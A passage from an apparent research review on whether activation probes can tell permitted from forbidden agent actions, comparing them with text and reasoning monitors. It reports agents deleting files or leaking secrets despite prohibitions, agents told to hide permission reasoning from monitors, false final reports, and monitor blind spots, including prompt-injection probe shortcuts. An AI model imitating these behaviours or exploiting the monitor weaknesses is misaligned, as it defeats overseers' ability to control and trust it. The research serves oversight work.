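Rana compared a ban to no instruction at all, which doesn't isolate the effect of "not". Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They tested six open models on pairs in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each model and language, they subtracted the activations for the positive sentence from those for the negative one and averaged the differences over 150 pairs.

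They then multiplied this average difference, or direction, by 2, 4 or 6 and added it to the activations at a sentence's tokens while the model translated the sentence. If the direction carries negation, adding it should make a positive sentence come out negative, and subtracting it should make a negative sentence come out positive. In Gemma-3-4B, adding the English direction worked on 98% of English sentences and subtracting it worked on 88%. Random directions almost never worked. The direction from one language usually worked in the others.

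Nguyen and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, changing one feature flipped at least 91% of sentences in each of the four languages. Fewer sentences flipped in Llama-3.1-8B, especially in Vietnamese.

The dense direction captures more than the word "not". In 44 cases, the models had translated Chinese negatives with words such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them. But the direction still represents negation, and a probe could easily learn that instead of permission unless the pairs balance "not" as Nadia's messages do.

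Nguyen and colleagues did not examine how "not" combines with the thing it negates. A model might build a new state for the combination, or it might only weaken the state for that thing. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They applied the logit lens to the middle layers' attention output at the last token. This output should raise the scores of words like "mammal" if the model builds a state for "not an amphibian", and lower the scores of words like "frog" if it only weakens "amphibian".

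In more than 80% of examples, the ten words the attention output most favoured included one related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In just over 30%, the ten least favoured words included one for the thing being negated. The criterion is generous, because one related word in any of nine layers was enough, but this is still decent evidence that a negated phrase can have its own internal representation.

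In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models still gave the answer to the question without "not". When models did change their answer, they weakened "Madrid" and strengthened a default alternative such as "Paris", which depended little on the answer they had to avoid. Negation also shifted the last token's activations in much the same direction regardless of the question. In Gemma-3-12B, subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

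If prohibitions work like this in agents, the model's state might encode that something is forbidden without clearly encoding what. A probe that reads this state could pass a test that uses pairs of separate prompts, but fail when one episode contains both a permitted file and a forbidden one.

### Activations under different permissions

Two studies from overlapping teams at the University of Science and Technology of China examined permission itself, though to see data rather than to take an action. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used questions that staff in five departments of a company might ask, where the right answer depends on the department. They compared the last token's activations for the same question under different permissions in Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B-it.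 In two-dimensional plots, the activations formed a separate cluster for each permission. They call the clusters distinguishable but "not strictly linearly separable", so a linear probe would make some mistakes.

Their method uses these clusters to control what the model reveals:

1. At each layer, they add the accuracy of a linear probe for the permission to a measure of how tightly the clusters hold together, and they keep the layers with the highest totals. These were layers 11–13 in Llama, 16–18 in Gemma and 19–21 in Qwen.
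2. They average the activations for each permission at those layers and call the average an anchor.
3. For a new question, they measure how far the activations are from the anchor for the user's permission. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is large, the system refuses.
4. At distances in between, they move the activations toward the user's anchor and slightly away from the others.

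Writing h for the activations, c for the user's anchor and cⱼ for the anchors of permissions the user lacks, the last step replaces h with

h + α(c − h) − β Σⱼ(cⱼ − h),

where the researchers used α = 0.6 and β = 0.02. With α = 0.6, more than half of the new vector comes from the anchor, which is an average over many questions. This intervention is therefore a good deal blunter than turning a permission dial.

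Violations, measured by how often restricted terms appeared in the answers, fell from 2.5% to 0.7% in Llama, from 4.7% to 0.9% in Qwen and from 3.6% to 0.5% in Gemma. With the access rules written into the prompt instead, the rates were 2.1%, 1.8% and 3.3%. Attackers who impersonated another role succeeded in about 9% of attempts, compared with about 29% when the prompt contained the rules.

Moving the activations probably didn't cause much of this. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues set α to 0, the violation rate was 1.3%, the same as at their chosen value. Setting β to 0 also left the rate unchanged, at 2.0%. The refusals in step 3 could account for much of the improvement.

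The clusters are also weaker evidence of a permission state than they look, because the prompts had to differ in the text that stated the permission. Activations that reflected only the department's name would cluster the same way.

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the change more directly. They ran questions about hospital records with a system prompt stating the user's access level, and again without any statement of permission. For each question and permission, they subtracted the last-token activations without the statement from those with it. Related permissions shifted the activations in similar directions, and stronger permissions produced larger shifts.

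The shifts were also concentrated in a few directions. Singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, showed that 13 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 17 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B held 80% of the shifts' energy (their summed squared length). Some of this concentration probably follows from the design, because the researchers analyzed 20 permission conditions, and 20 average shifts can span at most 20 dimensions, however complicated the model's handling of permission is. The comparison also mixes the effect of a particular permission with the effect of adding any system prompt about access.

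To control the model, Sun and colleagues learned a 32-dimensional subspace at layer 20. If R is the matrix that projects the activations h onto it, then z = Rh is the part they edit. For each permission level, they learned a matrix W and a vector b, and replaced h with

h + α Rᵀ(Wz + b − z),

with α = 0.5. They fitted R, W and b by training on answers that revealed only what the user could see, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

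A leak was any response containing a match with a record field that the user had no permission to see. With the rules in the prompt, Llama leaked in 9.0% of cases and Qwen in 42.2%. The intervention, a small edit at one layer, reduced these rates to 0% and 2.5%, a much stronger effect on behaviour than in the earlier study. Llama's answers included about the same share of the permitted information as before, and Qwen's included considerably more. The edit was trained to produce compliant answers, so its success shows that a small subspace is enough to control disclosure, but the unedited model may not use that subspace to decide what to disclose.

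### From words and roles to actions

Neither the banned-word experiments nor the access-control experiments cover everything involved in an agent's permission. A model obeys a ban on "beans" by choosing another word at a single step, but deleting a database may take several tool calls, and the command may share no words with the prohibition. Rana's violation rates also reflect prompts that practically dictate the banned answer. An agent usually has other ways to finish its task, and the agents that Fayyazi and colleagues tested took the forbidden action far less often.

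Roles are different because they apply to a whole conversation. A clerk at access level 2 has the same rights for every question, and the prompt states the level. An agent may have to combine a policy with the age of a backup or the status of a ticket to work out whether it has permission, and that permission can change halfway through a task. The clusters and shifts show that models carry a stated access level forward to the last token, but not that they work out a permission nobody has stated.

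None of these experiments used paired prompts that explicitly permit and forbid the same action. They mostly compared bans and access levels with no instruction or with other access levels. At most, they show that a prohibition can leave the forbidden concept almost fully represented and still change the activations enough to alter the output. This makes the forbidden prompt a hard negative for a probe, but a probe could still detect whether the action is permitted.

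### Information the model has but does not use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may pick up accidental cues, fit noise, or detect a property that later layers never use. High accuracy doesn't rule out the last possibility, because training a probe only requires that activations differ between the two classes.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number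 of features that ranked highly only for similarity to the probe and 1% for random features.

A model can also contain the right information when its answer is wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of cases where the model answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues found something similar for negation in Llama-3.1-8B, which preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts, although the negation moved its preference in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs. Blocking attention in the later layers raised accuracy to 67.8%, so an earlier part of the model had handled the negation better than the final answer suggested.

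Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and steering experiments fill only part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues added at least twice the natural difference between the sentences, so their results show what the direction can do when pushed hard. A matched pair allows a gentler test. If φ_F and φ_P are the activations for the forbidding and permitting prompts and w is the probe's direction, replacing φ_F with

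φ_F + [w·(φ_P − φ_F)/(w·w)]·w

gives the forbidding prompt the permitting prompt's probe score and changes nothing else. If the agent then takes the action about as often as it does with permission, the model uses what the probe reads. If its behaviour doesn't change, the probe may be reading information that the model ignores, at least at that layer and token. Random directions of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the agent's behaviour.

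A probe can help a developer detect violations even if it picks up information that doesn't determine the model's behaviour. If an agent reads a prohibition and breaks it anyway, a probe that still detects the prohibition in the model's activations could flag the violation. Preventing violations by editing activations requires a direction that affects the model's behaviour, so a probe that works for detection may not work for prevention.

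## Whether a probe sees more than the text shows

A developer can also look for violations by reading the agent's text, without examining the model's internals. The two prompts in a matched pair differ in visible text, so a program that reads the text can in principle tell them apart. A probe that also tells them apart may therefore provide no information beyond what is in the text.

### Situations with identical text

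No monitor can distinguish two situations if its input is the same in both. Xiao (2026) states this as a proposition in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. A situation w includes the user, the policy in force, the task, the records the agent has retrieved and the reply it proposes. O(w) is the part of w that the monitor can see, and A(w) is 1 if the agent has permission and 0 if it doesn't. If O(w₀) = O(w₁) but A(w₀) ≠ A(w₁), no deterministic function of O is right in both situations, and a randomized one is right half the time, averaged over the two.

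A deterministic monitor gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A randomized monitor answers "authorized" with the same probability p in both cases, so its average accuracy is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

Suppose Nadia posts her decision about the March backups in a chat that the agent can't open. The agent reads a file listing and a request to free up space, then prepares to delete the backups. Its prompt is the same whether she wrote "You may" or "You may not". A monitor that flags 70% of such deletions will flag forbidden and permitted ones at the same rate, so it will be right about 70% of the forbidden deletions and 30% of the permitted ones.

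Xiao built 64 pairs of this kind, in which the two prompts have byte-identical text but opposite policies, stored outside the text. A rule that always gave the same answer got 64 of 128 decisions right, and a rule that used the policy got all 128. The construction guarantees both numbers, so they illustrate the proposition but don't test any real monitor.

The proposition covers probes too, since identical prompts produce identical activations. Fayyazi and colleagues prove the equivalent for their agents up to the point where the decisive fact appears. In practice, rounding changes activations slightly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changes in batch size or numerical precision disturb activations, but at the prompt the noise is small and has no systematic direction, so a probe can't use it to tell what Nadia wrote.

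The remedy is to fetch the missing fact before acting. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a gate that does this, together with a detector for violations the model commits knowingly. In a live test with gpt-oss, violations fell from 13.7% to 4.2% of episodes, but task success fell by 4.6 points, more than the limit the researchers had set in advance.

A probe on the agent could also beat a guardrail just because the agent had more text. For example, the guardrail might receive only the proposed email, while the agent was also given the policy.

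### Pairs that state the difference

Once Nadia's message is in the prompt, the proposition no longer applies. Some function of the text separates any set of such pairs, even if it is only a lookup table, so a perfect probe can't show that the activations contain something the text lacks. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. If X is the text, h(X) the activations and Y the label, then

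I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on linear probes, makes the same point about neural networks, which never add information from one layer to the next.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) bounds how much better an ideal activation monitor can do than an ideal monitor of the input and written reasoning. The bound depends on how much the activations reveal about the label beyond that text. If the text monitor has every token the agent has, this extra information is zero, because the text and the fixed weights determine the activations.

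Real monitors have limited computation, so processing can make information much easier for them to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, the encrypted and plain versions are equally informative, but any practical classifier does better on the plain one. Similarly, a model that has compared a backup's age with a 90-day limit may represent the result in a form that a linear probe can use, while a classifier that uses word counts would have to learn the comparison itself.

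A probe's lead over a text monitor depends on which monitor the researchers chose and how they trained it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which compares probes with text predictors on stories, says its test measures an advantage over those predictors, not whether the text lacks the information. Text monitors can fail badly even when the text shows whether an action is authorized. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a monitor called AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 matched authorized ones when outside text agreed with the user. When the outside text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48.

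A probe can also outperform a text classifier because it has more input. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat a word-count classifier only modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards. But the classifier was given only the prompt, while the later probes could also draw on the model's reasoning.

### Three monitors on the same actions

Fayyazi and colleagues compared the probe with two text monitors that read the same history and reasoning as the agent. One was the trained word-count classifier, and the other was Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning monitor not trained on the labels. The table gives AUROCs within each model and task template.

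| What the monitor has to tell apart | Probe | Text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the decisive fact: agents that will break the prohibition from those that won't | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Just before the command: violations from the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Just before the command: violations from the same action with permission | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
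| Just before the command: violations from both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

Only the comparison with the permitted action tests whether a monitor tracks permission, and both text monitors beat the probe on it. The probe trailed the classifier by 0.028 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.036). Fayyazi and colleagues explain that the permitted version states the permission in its text, where a text monitor can find it. In the comparison with the agent's other actions, the probe clearly beat the classifier just before the command, so it was better at recognizing that a critical action was coming.

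The researchers preregistered their main tests, fixing the analysis before they collected the data. The main tests at the point just before the command used both kinds of negative, and they failed. The probe scored 0.007 higher than the classifier, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 3,424 of 43,210 actions that the reasoning monitor also scored, the probe scored 0.022 lower than the monitor.

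The probe passed the tests just after the decisive fact. It scored 0.580, which is not far above chance, and beat the classifier by 0.034 and the reasoning monitor by 0.065. These leads are real but small. Every episode in that comparison forbade the action, so the result shows that the probe had some advantage in predicting which agents would disobey, but it doesn't show whether the probe tracks permission.

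The probe's advantage disappeared as the agents worked. Two actions before the violation, the text classifier scored 0.714 and the probe 0.660. One action before, the scores were 0.778 and 0.756, a gap that could be due to chance. By then the agents had written down much of their plan.

In gpt-oss, the text revealed more than a probe did. The agent mentioned authorization in its reasoning in 91% of its knowing violations, but a probe trained to recover the decisive fact from its activations succeeded in only 3%. The same kind of probe succeeded in 94% of Muse's violations. The failure could lie in the probe or in how gpt-oss represents the fact. Either way, a developer relying on the activations would have missed information that was in the text.

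An agent can also leave its motives out of the text. In some episodes, the researchers told agents that a monitor flagged any reasoning about permissions and that they should write only about technical steps. In a preregistered test that passed, the probe predicted false final reports better than the reasoning monitor (0.809 against 0.652). The trained classifier scored 0.777, too close to the probe's score to show which was better. The instruction gave the probe no advantage in detecting the violations themselves. The reasoning monitor flagged 96% of violating turns and the probe 85%, at thresholds meant to produce equal false alarms.

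### Disclosures under pressure

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested agents whose operator had forbidden them to reveal a secret, such as a deployment token. A colleague agent pressed them to reveal it. Before each output, monitors predicted whether it would contain the secret. Raghav compared outputs only within the same scenario and round of conversation.

| Monitor | Qwen3-32B, scenarios not used in training | gpt-oss-20b, scenarios not used in training | Qwen3-32B, new episodes |
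|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Untrained monitor (Jev) | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. It read the conversation and tool results, with the secret masked. On gpt-oss it mostly detected pressure, which was the same for every output in a comparison group, and it ranked the leaks below the refusals. Across all scenarios and rounds together, its AUROC was 0.86.

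The text classifier, which counted words and two-word phrases, led Jev by a wide margin and trailed the probe by about 0.04. On the new Qwen episodes, its gap with the probe shrank to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Raghav concludes that most of the probe's lead over Jev came from training on labelled examples and that activations added at most a small edge. This seems right, and training could similarly explain much of a probe's lead over any language model not trained on such examples.

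The classifier's score also depended heavily on its input. On Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.93 when given only the latest message but 0.71 when given the whole prompt, much of which was a fixed template. Raghav reports the better version for each model. Using only the whole-prompt version would have made the probe's lead look like 0.25.

Monitors that read gpt-oss's private reasoning did poorly too. Jev scored 0.60 and GPT-5-nano 0.36, while a probe on the same reasoning scored 0.93. These monitors were also untrained, so the gap has the same two possible causes.

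Raghav's preregistered test of the reasoning probe on new gpt-oss episodes required only that the lower end of the AUROC's 95% interval exceed 0.5. The probe passed with an AUROC of 0.91 (0.78 to 0.99), but a word counter could also pass such a test. For Qwen, Raghav fixed a plan after collecting the episodes but before comparing predictions with outcomes. The task was to predict whether a leak would come in the current round or the next. The probe passed by scoring 0.68, above chance, and by improving on the weaker of two text monitors. Adding it to the stronger monitor gave no clear gain, as Raghav had predicted in the plan.

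The probe did not track permission. Raghav replayed 38 leaks from Qwen with the operator's rule changed to permit sharing. The median score didn't change, and 32 leaks crossed the alarm threshold, compared with 31 under the original rule. The replayed prompts still contained the agent's earlier refusals, which could have kept the scores high, so Raghav also ran new episodes under a permitting rule. When the agent had just read the secret, 98% of forbidden disclosures and 97% of permitted ones raised an alarm. At other times, the rates were 61% and 33%. That difference may reflect pressure rather than permission, because no agent with permission had resisted before sharing.

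### What would count as reading permission

A probe that tracks permission should keep working when the wording changes, and should lose less performance than a text classifier trained on the same examples. The evidence from harmful requests is discouraging, since Tsatsos's probes lost more performance than the text classifier did on prompts written by other authors.

New kinds of permission rules are a harder test for a probe than new phrasings. When Fayyazi and colleagues tested their probe on families of rules left out of its training, its AUROC for distinguishing an action without permission from the same action with permission was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on every family. They had set 0.05 as the largest acceptable loss, so they count the test as failed. Still, the 0.81 is some of the better evidence that a probe can go beyond familiar wording. The loss was small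 for access grants (0.94 to 0.90) and large for budgets and service limits (0.97 to 0.64), which are constraints and not permissions in the ordinary sense. These figures cover only the probe, and a text classifier retrained without the same families might have held up as well.

Revocation allows a stricter test. In one prompt, Nadia sends "You may delete the March backups" and, an hour later, "Do not delete the March backups". In the other, she sends the same messages in the opposite order. In both, the later message overrides the earlier one. The prompts contain the same words, so a classifier that counts single words gives them the same score, for the reason in Xiao's proof. A probe that separates them is responding to more than vocabulary. But it could be following whichever message came last, so the test also needs cases in which an earlier permission still holds, as in the pairs Choi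 and colleagues gave to language models.

The 0.580 result is modest evidence that a probe predicts an agent's behaviour before the agent writes its plan. An early signal can't show that the probe detects permission, though, because the permission is already in the text by the time the activations can reflect it.

Separate scores can also hide what a probe adds, since two monitors with the same AUROC may catch different violations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure the information in a representation that a baseline lacks. In their framework, if H is the lowest average prediction loss that a chosen family of classifiers can reach, B the baseline and h the activations, the gain is

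H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h).

A test for permission would train one classifier on the text features and another on the text features plus the activations. Fayyazi and colleagues ran a similar test for false reports. The combined classifier's AUROC was 0.040 lower than the text-only classifier's, so it failed the preregistered test for a gain.

### The value of a tie

A probe that only matches a text monitor can still be worth using if it needs less computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals for misuse classifiers that save computation by reusing a model's internal features instead of running a second language model over the text. In the tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, the probe added about 100,000 arithmetic operations to an agent turn of 1.7 to 32 trillion. The reasoning monitor needed 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn, even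 when it reused earlier work. The monitor took 33 seconds per action, while the probe took less than a tenth of a second when it had to rerun the agent's model.

When used as a gate just before the command, the probe prevented about as many violations as the reasoning monitor. The preregistered prediction that it would prevent more failed, but matching the monitor is still a good result because the probe costs less to run.

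Saving compute is a weaker argument for the probe over a trained word counter, which also needs no second language model. Raghav points out that a text classifier works on agents whose weights an overseer can't inspect. The better argument for the probe is that most of an agent's actions are routine. The probe is the worst of the three methods at telling permitted critical actions from forbidden ones. But if routine actions make up 90% of the negatives and permitted critical actions 10%, the AUROCs in the table from Fayyazi and colleagues average to 0.978 for the probe, 0.930 for the reasoning monitor and 0.919 for the classifier.

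Fayyazi and colleagues suggest screening every action with the probe and sending only flagged ones to a slower check. The reasoning monitor takes 33 seconds per action, so it would need about nine hours to review 1,000 actions one at a time. If the probe flagged 10% of them, reviewing those 100 would take 55 minutes.

The slower check has to use information the probe lacks. Raghav required a text monitor to agree with the probe before halting an agent, with thresholds that halted at most one in twenty of the episodes without a leak. The best pairing caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav recommends escalating to a person, a stronger model or a check on the drafted reply. For permission, asking the owner may be the most useful check.

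## Whether training on matched pairs repairs a probe

A probe that scores a permitted deletion almost as high as a forbidden one could be failing for two reasons. The model's activations may not separate the two cases in a way a simple classifier can use, in which case no choice of training examples will help. Or the activations may separate them, but the probe could classify its training examples without using that difference. Researchers can find out which by changing only the training examples and keeping the model, layer and type of classifier the same. If the new probe separates forbidden from permitted actions, including in kinds of pair it didn't train on, the activations already contained the information.

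There is some reason to think a probe's faults come from its training examples. A common way to build a probe for deception is to run a model under two contrasting instructions and train the probe on the difference. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions was the dominant influence on how well such a probe worked.

The effect of matched pairs also depends on how the probe is fitted. In the simplified residual stream used earlier, a forbidding prompt was at (10, 1), a permitting prompt at (10, 0) and a weather prompt at (0, 0). Suppose half of the negatives are weather prompts and half are permitting prompts. Their average is (5, 0), so a difference-of-means probe gets the direction (5, 1) and scores the three prompts 51, 50 and 0, which barely separates the forbidding prompt from the permitting one. Logistic regression does better with the same examples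 because it is fitted to classify each one correctly, not just to the average of the negatives. For example, weights of (0, 2) and a constant of −1 give the forbidding prompt a score of 1 and both of the others −1.

### Shortcuts in injection probes

The fullest test of matched training comes from *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, published in October 2026. The researchers ran six open models through AgentDojo's four simulated applications (banking, office work, Slack and travel), with about 23,000 runs per model. They probed the activations just before the agent acted to detect whether it had just read injected text.

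The usual training data for such probes takes its negatives from other moments in the same attacked runs. Attacks occur at predictable points in these runs and usually make the tool output longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98, compared with 0.97–1.00 for the probes.

In harder tests, the seven-number classifier fell to 0.65–0.75 against clean twins (the same moment in a run without the injection). The researchers also wrote look-alikes, which put a harmless notice, such as a change of meeting time, in the formatted block that the attacks used. At the default threshold, the usual probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes.

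Besides the clean twins and attack-free runs described earlier, the researchers added a look-alike of each attack in the formatted block to the training negatives. They kept the ordinary negatives and added the attacker's request as plain text to the positives, so that formatting alone would not predict the label.

They changed the classifier as well as the training data. The usual probe was a linear layer trained for five passes over the data, and the new one was logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also fitted the new classifier to the old data. The table gives medians over the six models. "Familiar" applications appeared in training, though with mostly different tasks.

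| Applications | Probe | AUROC, attacks against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Old classifier, old data | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 98% | 79% |
| Familiar | New classifier, old data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| Familiar | New classifier, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% | 95% |
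| New | Old classifier, old data | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 95% | 80% |
| New | New classifier, old data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 89% | 69% |
| New | New classifier, matched data | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 58% | 82% |

The last column counts attacks that the agent fell for, at a stricter threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

In familiar applications, false alarms on twins fell by 63 points, 21 from the new classifier and 42 from the new data. Nearly all of the improvement on look-alikes came from the data (84 of 87 points), and most of the extra attacks caught came from the classifier (12 of 16 points). These splits are approximate because they are differences between medians. They also depend on the order in which the changes were made, since the researchers do not report results for the old classifier with the matched data.

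They also added each kind of example separately, using the new classifier at a fixed layer. Twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. The same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%, so much of the improvement came from matching the position. Look-alikes alone cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of the twins. Each kind of negative mainly reduced the probe's reliance on the cue it was built to match, which suggests that a permission probe needs a separate kind of negative for each cue it should ignore.

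For this task, the training data caused most of the false alarms. Training on matched pairs also improved a text classifier that uses weighted word counts from the latest tool output instead of activations. It flagged 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications, down from 81%.

### What the probe lost in new applications

When the researchers trained on two applications and tested on the other two, false alarms on clean twins fell from 39% to 6% with the classifier held fixed, but AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. The probe barely improved at ranking attacks above their twins. Its scores fell for both, which also explains why it flagged 58% of plain-text attacks instead of 89%.

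A fairer comparison sets each probe's threshold so that it flags 5% of clean twins. The next table shows the share of attacks caught at that threshold, using the new classifier throughout.

| Model | Familiar applications, old data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, old data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 98% | 90% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 96% | 26% | 31% |
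| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 67% | 80% | 62% | 54% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 66% | 95% | 58% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70% | 88% | 49% | 82% |

Training on matched pairs improved every model's probe in applications seen in training, but only Gemma-4's improved much in new ones. Qwen3.5 is the most worrying case, since its probe caught 96% of attacks in the applications it had trained on and 31% elsewhere. The probes may do well in familiar applications partly by memorizing strings, because AgentDojo reuses one attacker account within each application.

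Some kinds of matched data also reduce the number of attacks a probe catches. Adding only the attack-free runs to the old data raised the share of successful attacks caught in new applications from 76% to 97%, but the probe still flagged 65% of look-alikes at the default threshold. Adding the look-alikes and plain-text attacks as well lowered that to 10%, but the probe then caught only 82% of successful attacks. A developer who can easily run a slower second check might prefer the probe trained with only the attack-free runs added.

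The attacks that the matched probe missed were often harmless in practice. For four of the six models, the agent fell for far fewer of them than of the attacks the probe caught. This makes the misses less worrying for an injection monitor, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a permission probe that misses a forbidden action the agent is about to take.

### Other remedies

Researchers have proposed several other ways to stop probes from relying on wording or subject. The evidence for these is thinner.

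*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a remedy, Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary. In the paper's pilot study, it did substantially better than standard probes on pairs of this kind, but that is the easiest test for it to pass, since it trains on them.

Google's *AASE* (2026) also trains probes on contrasting pairs, to separate signs of danger from topic and style. One of its probes caught all 262 attacks in InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, on each of seven models. However, *AASE* gives AUROCs as low as 0.88 on that benchmark. A threshold low enough to catch every attack also flags every harmless example that scores above the lowest-scoring attack, which at an AUROC of 0.88 is at least 12% of the harmless examples.

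Another AASE probe checks compliance with company policies, and its AUROC was 0.97–1.00 on three of them. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing permission. But a probe trained for one fixed policy can succeed by recognizing the subjects that the policy restricts, whereas a matched pair keeps the subject the same and changes what the policy allows. The results are also only for finished probes, so they don't show how much the pairing contributed.

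Another approach matches style but not subject. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict whether a model would refuse a request. They paired prompts that a model should refuse with prompts that it should answer, and had a language model rewrite each in the style of the other. The dataset had 4,982 prompts to refuse and 5,000 to answer. Swapping styles makes tone a poor guide to the label, but the prompts to refuse still concern more dangerous subjects. For permission probes, style swapping would fix a dataset in which prohibitions sound like security policies and the negatives sound like casual requests, but it would not teach a probe to distinguish two messages about the same backups.

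*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* changes how a probe combines evidence. Probes that monitor text as it arrives score each token, and the usual training methods let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. The researchers argue that better data alone won't fix this, because an earlier system trained on plenty of harmless specialist text and still raised false alarms. Their probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and then, during training, averages the K highest windows:

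z = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K windows with the highest z̄ₜ,

with K = 8. Training also penalizes uneven window scores in harmless examples.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. In a test on chemical weapons, most of its advantage over the earlier system came from averaging the top windows, which raised a version of AUROC weighted toward low false-alarm rates from 78.9% to 81.0% on Llama-3.1. The penalty raised it to 81.7%. Scores varied by more than 2 points between runs, so the Llama gain could be due to chance. The gains on Qwen3 and Gemma-2 were 2.8 and 1.7 points, with less variation.

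The averaging rule is weaker than it seems because the windows overlap. If one token scores 32 and all the others score 0, sixteen consecutive windows have an average of 2, and the top eight can all depend on that one token. The penalty discourages such spikes, but only in harmless training examples. The approach also suits permission poorly, because a single line can settle whether an agent may delete the backups, and a probe that needs evidence from several places could miss it.

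### When training pairs stop being a test

Once a probe has been trained on many matched pairs, a high score on more of them is weaker evidence that it tracks permission. The score shows that the probe can tell permitting prompts from forbidding ones, but it may do so using a phrase the builder puts in every permitting prompt, or the way one template states the decisive fact.

In a small example from the injection study, all of the training look-alikes used one attack template. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other templates, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the template it had trained on. The same classifier trained without matched data had flagged 92%, so some of the improvement carried over. The matched probe had also never trained on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.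 It flagged 33% of these, down from 81% without matched data.

The first version of Schwarz's paper, from July 2026, measured the effect more systematically. Schwarz used 163 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests to train three kinds of probe on activations from three models. The table shows how AUROC changed with what Schwarz held out of training, and compares the probes with text classifiers that used weighted counts of words or characters.

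| What the probe had not seen in training | Probes | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The test pair itself | 0.89–0.93 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Any pair from the same category of danger | 0.82–0.89 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Any pair on the same topic | 0.81–0.87 | 0.68–0.74 |
| Any pair from the same generation batch | 0.66–0.78 | 0.56–0.60 |

Pairs generated in the same batch probably share phrasing, and both the probes and the text classifiers seem to have learned some of it. Splitting only by pair would have hidden this. The probes still scored higher than the text classifiers in every row, so their scores weren't entirely due to wording that a word count can detect.

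The pair-trained probes also failed on prompts from outside the set. At thresholds that caught 95% of harmful requests in the pairs, they flagged 80–100% of the safe but alarming prompts in XSTest. They had been trained only on pairs about sensitive subjects, so other kinds of prompts, like Nadia's message about 40 gigabytes, could get any score. The injection researchers avoided most of this problem by training on both matched and ordinary negatives. In familiar applications, their probe sent about 74,000 of every million tool outputs to a second check at the default threshold, down from 315,000.

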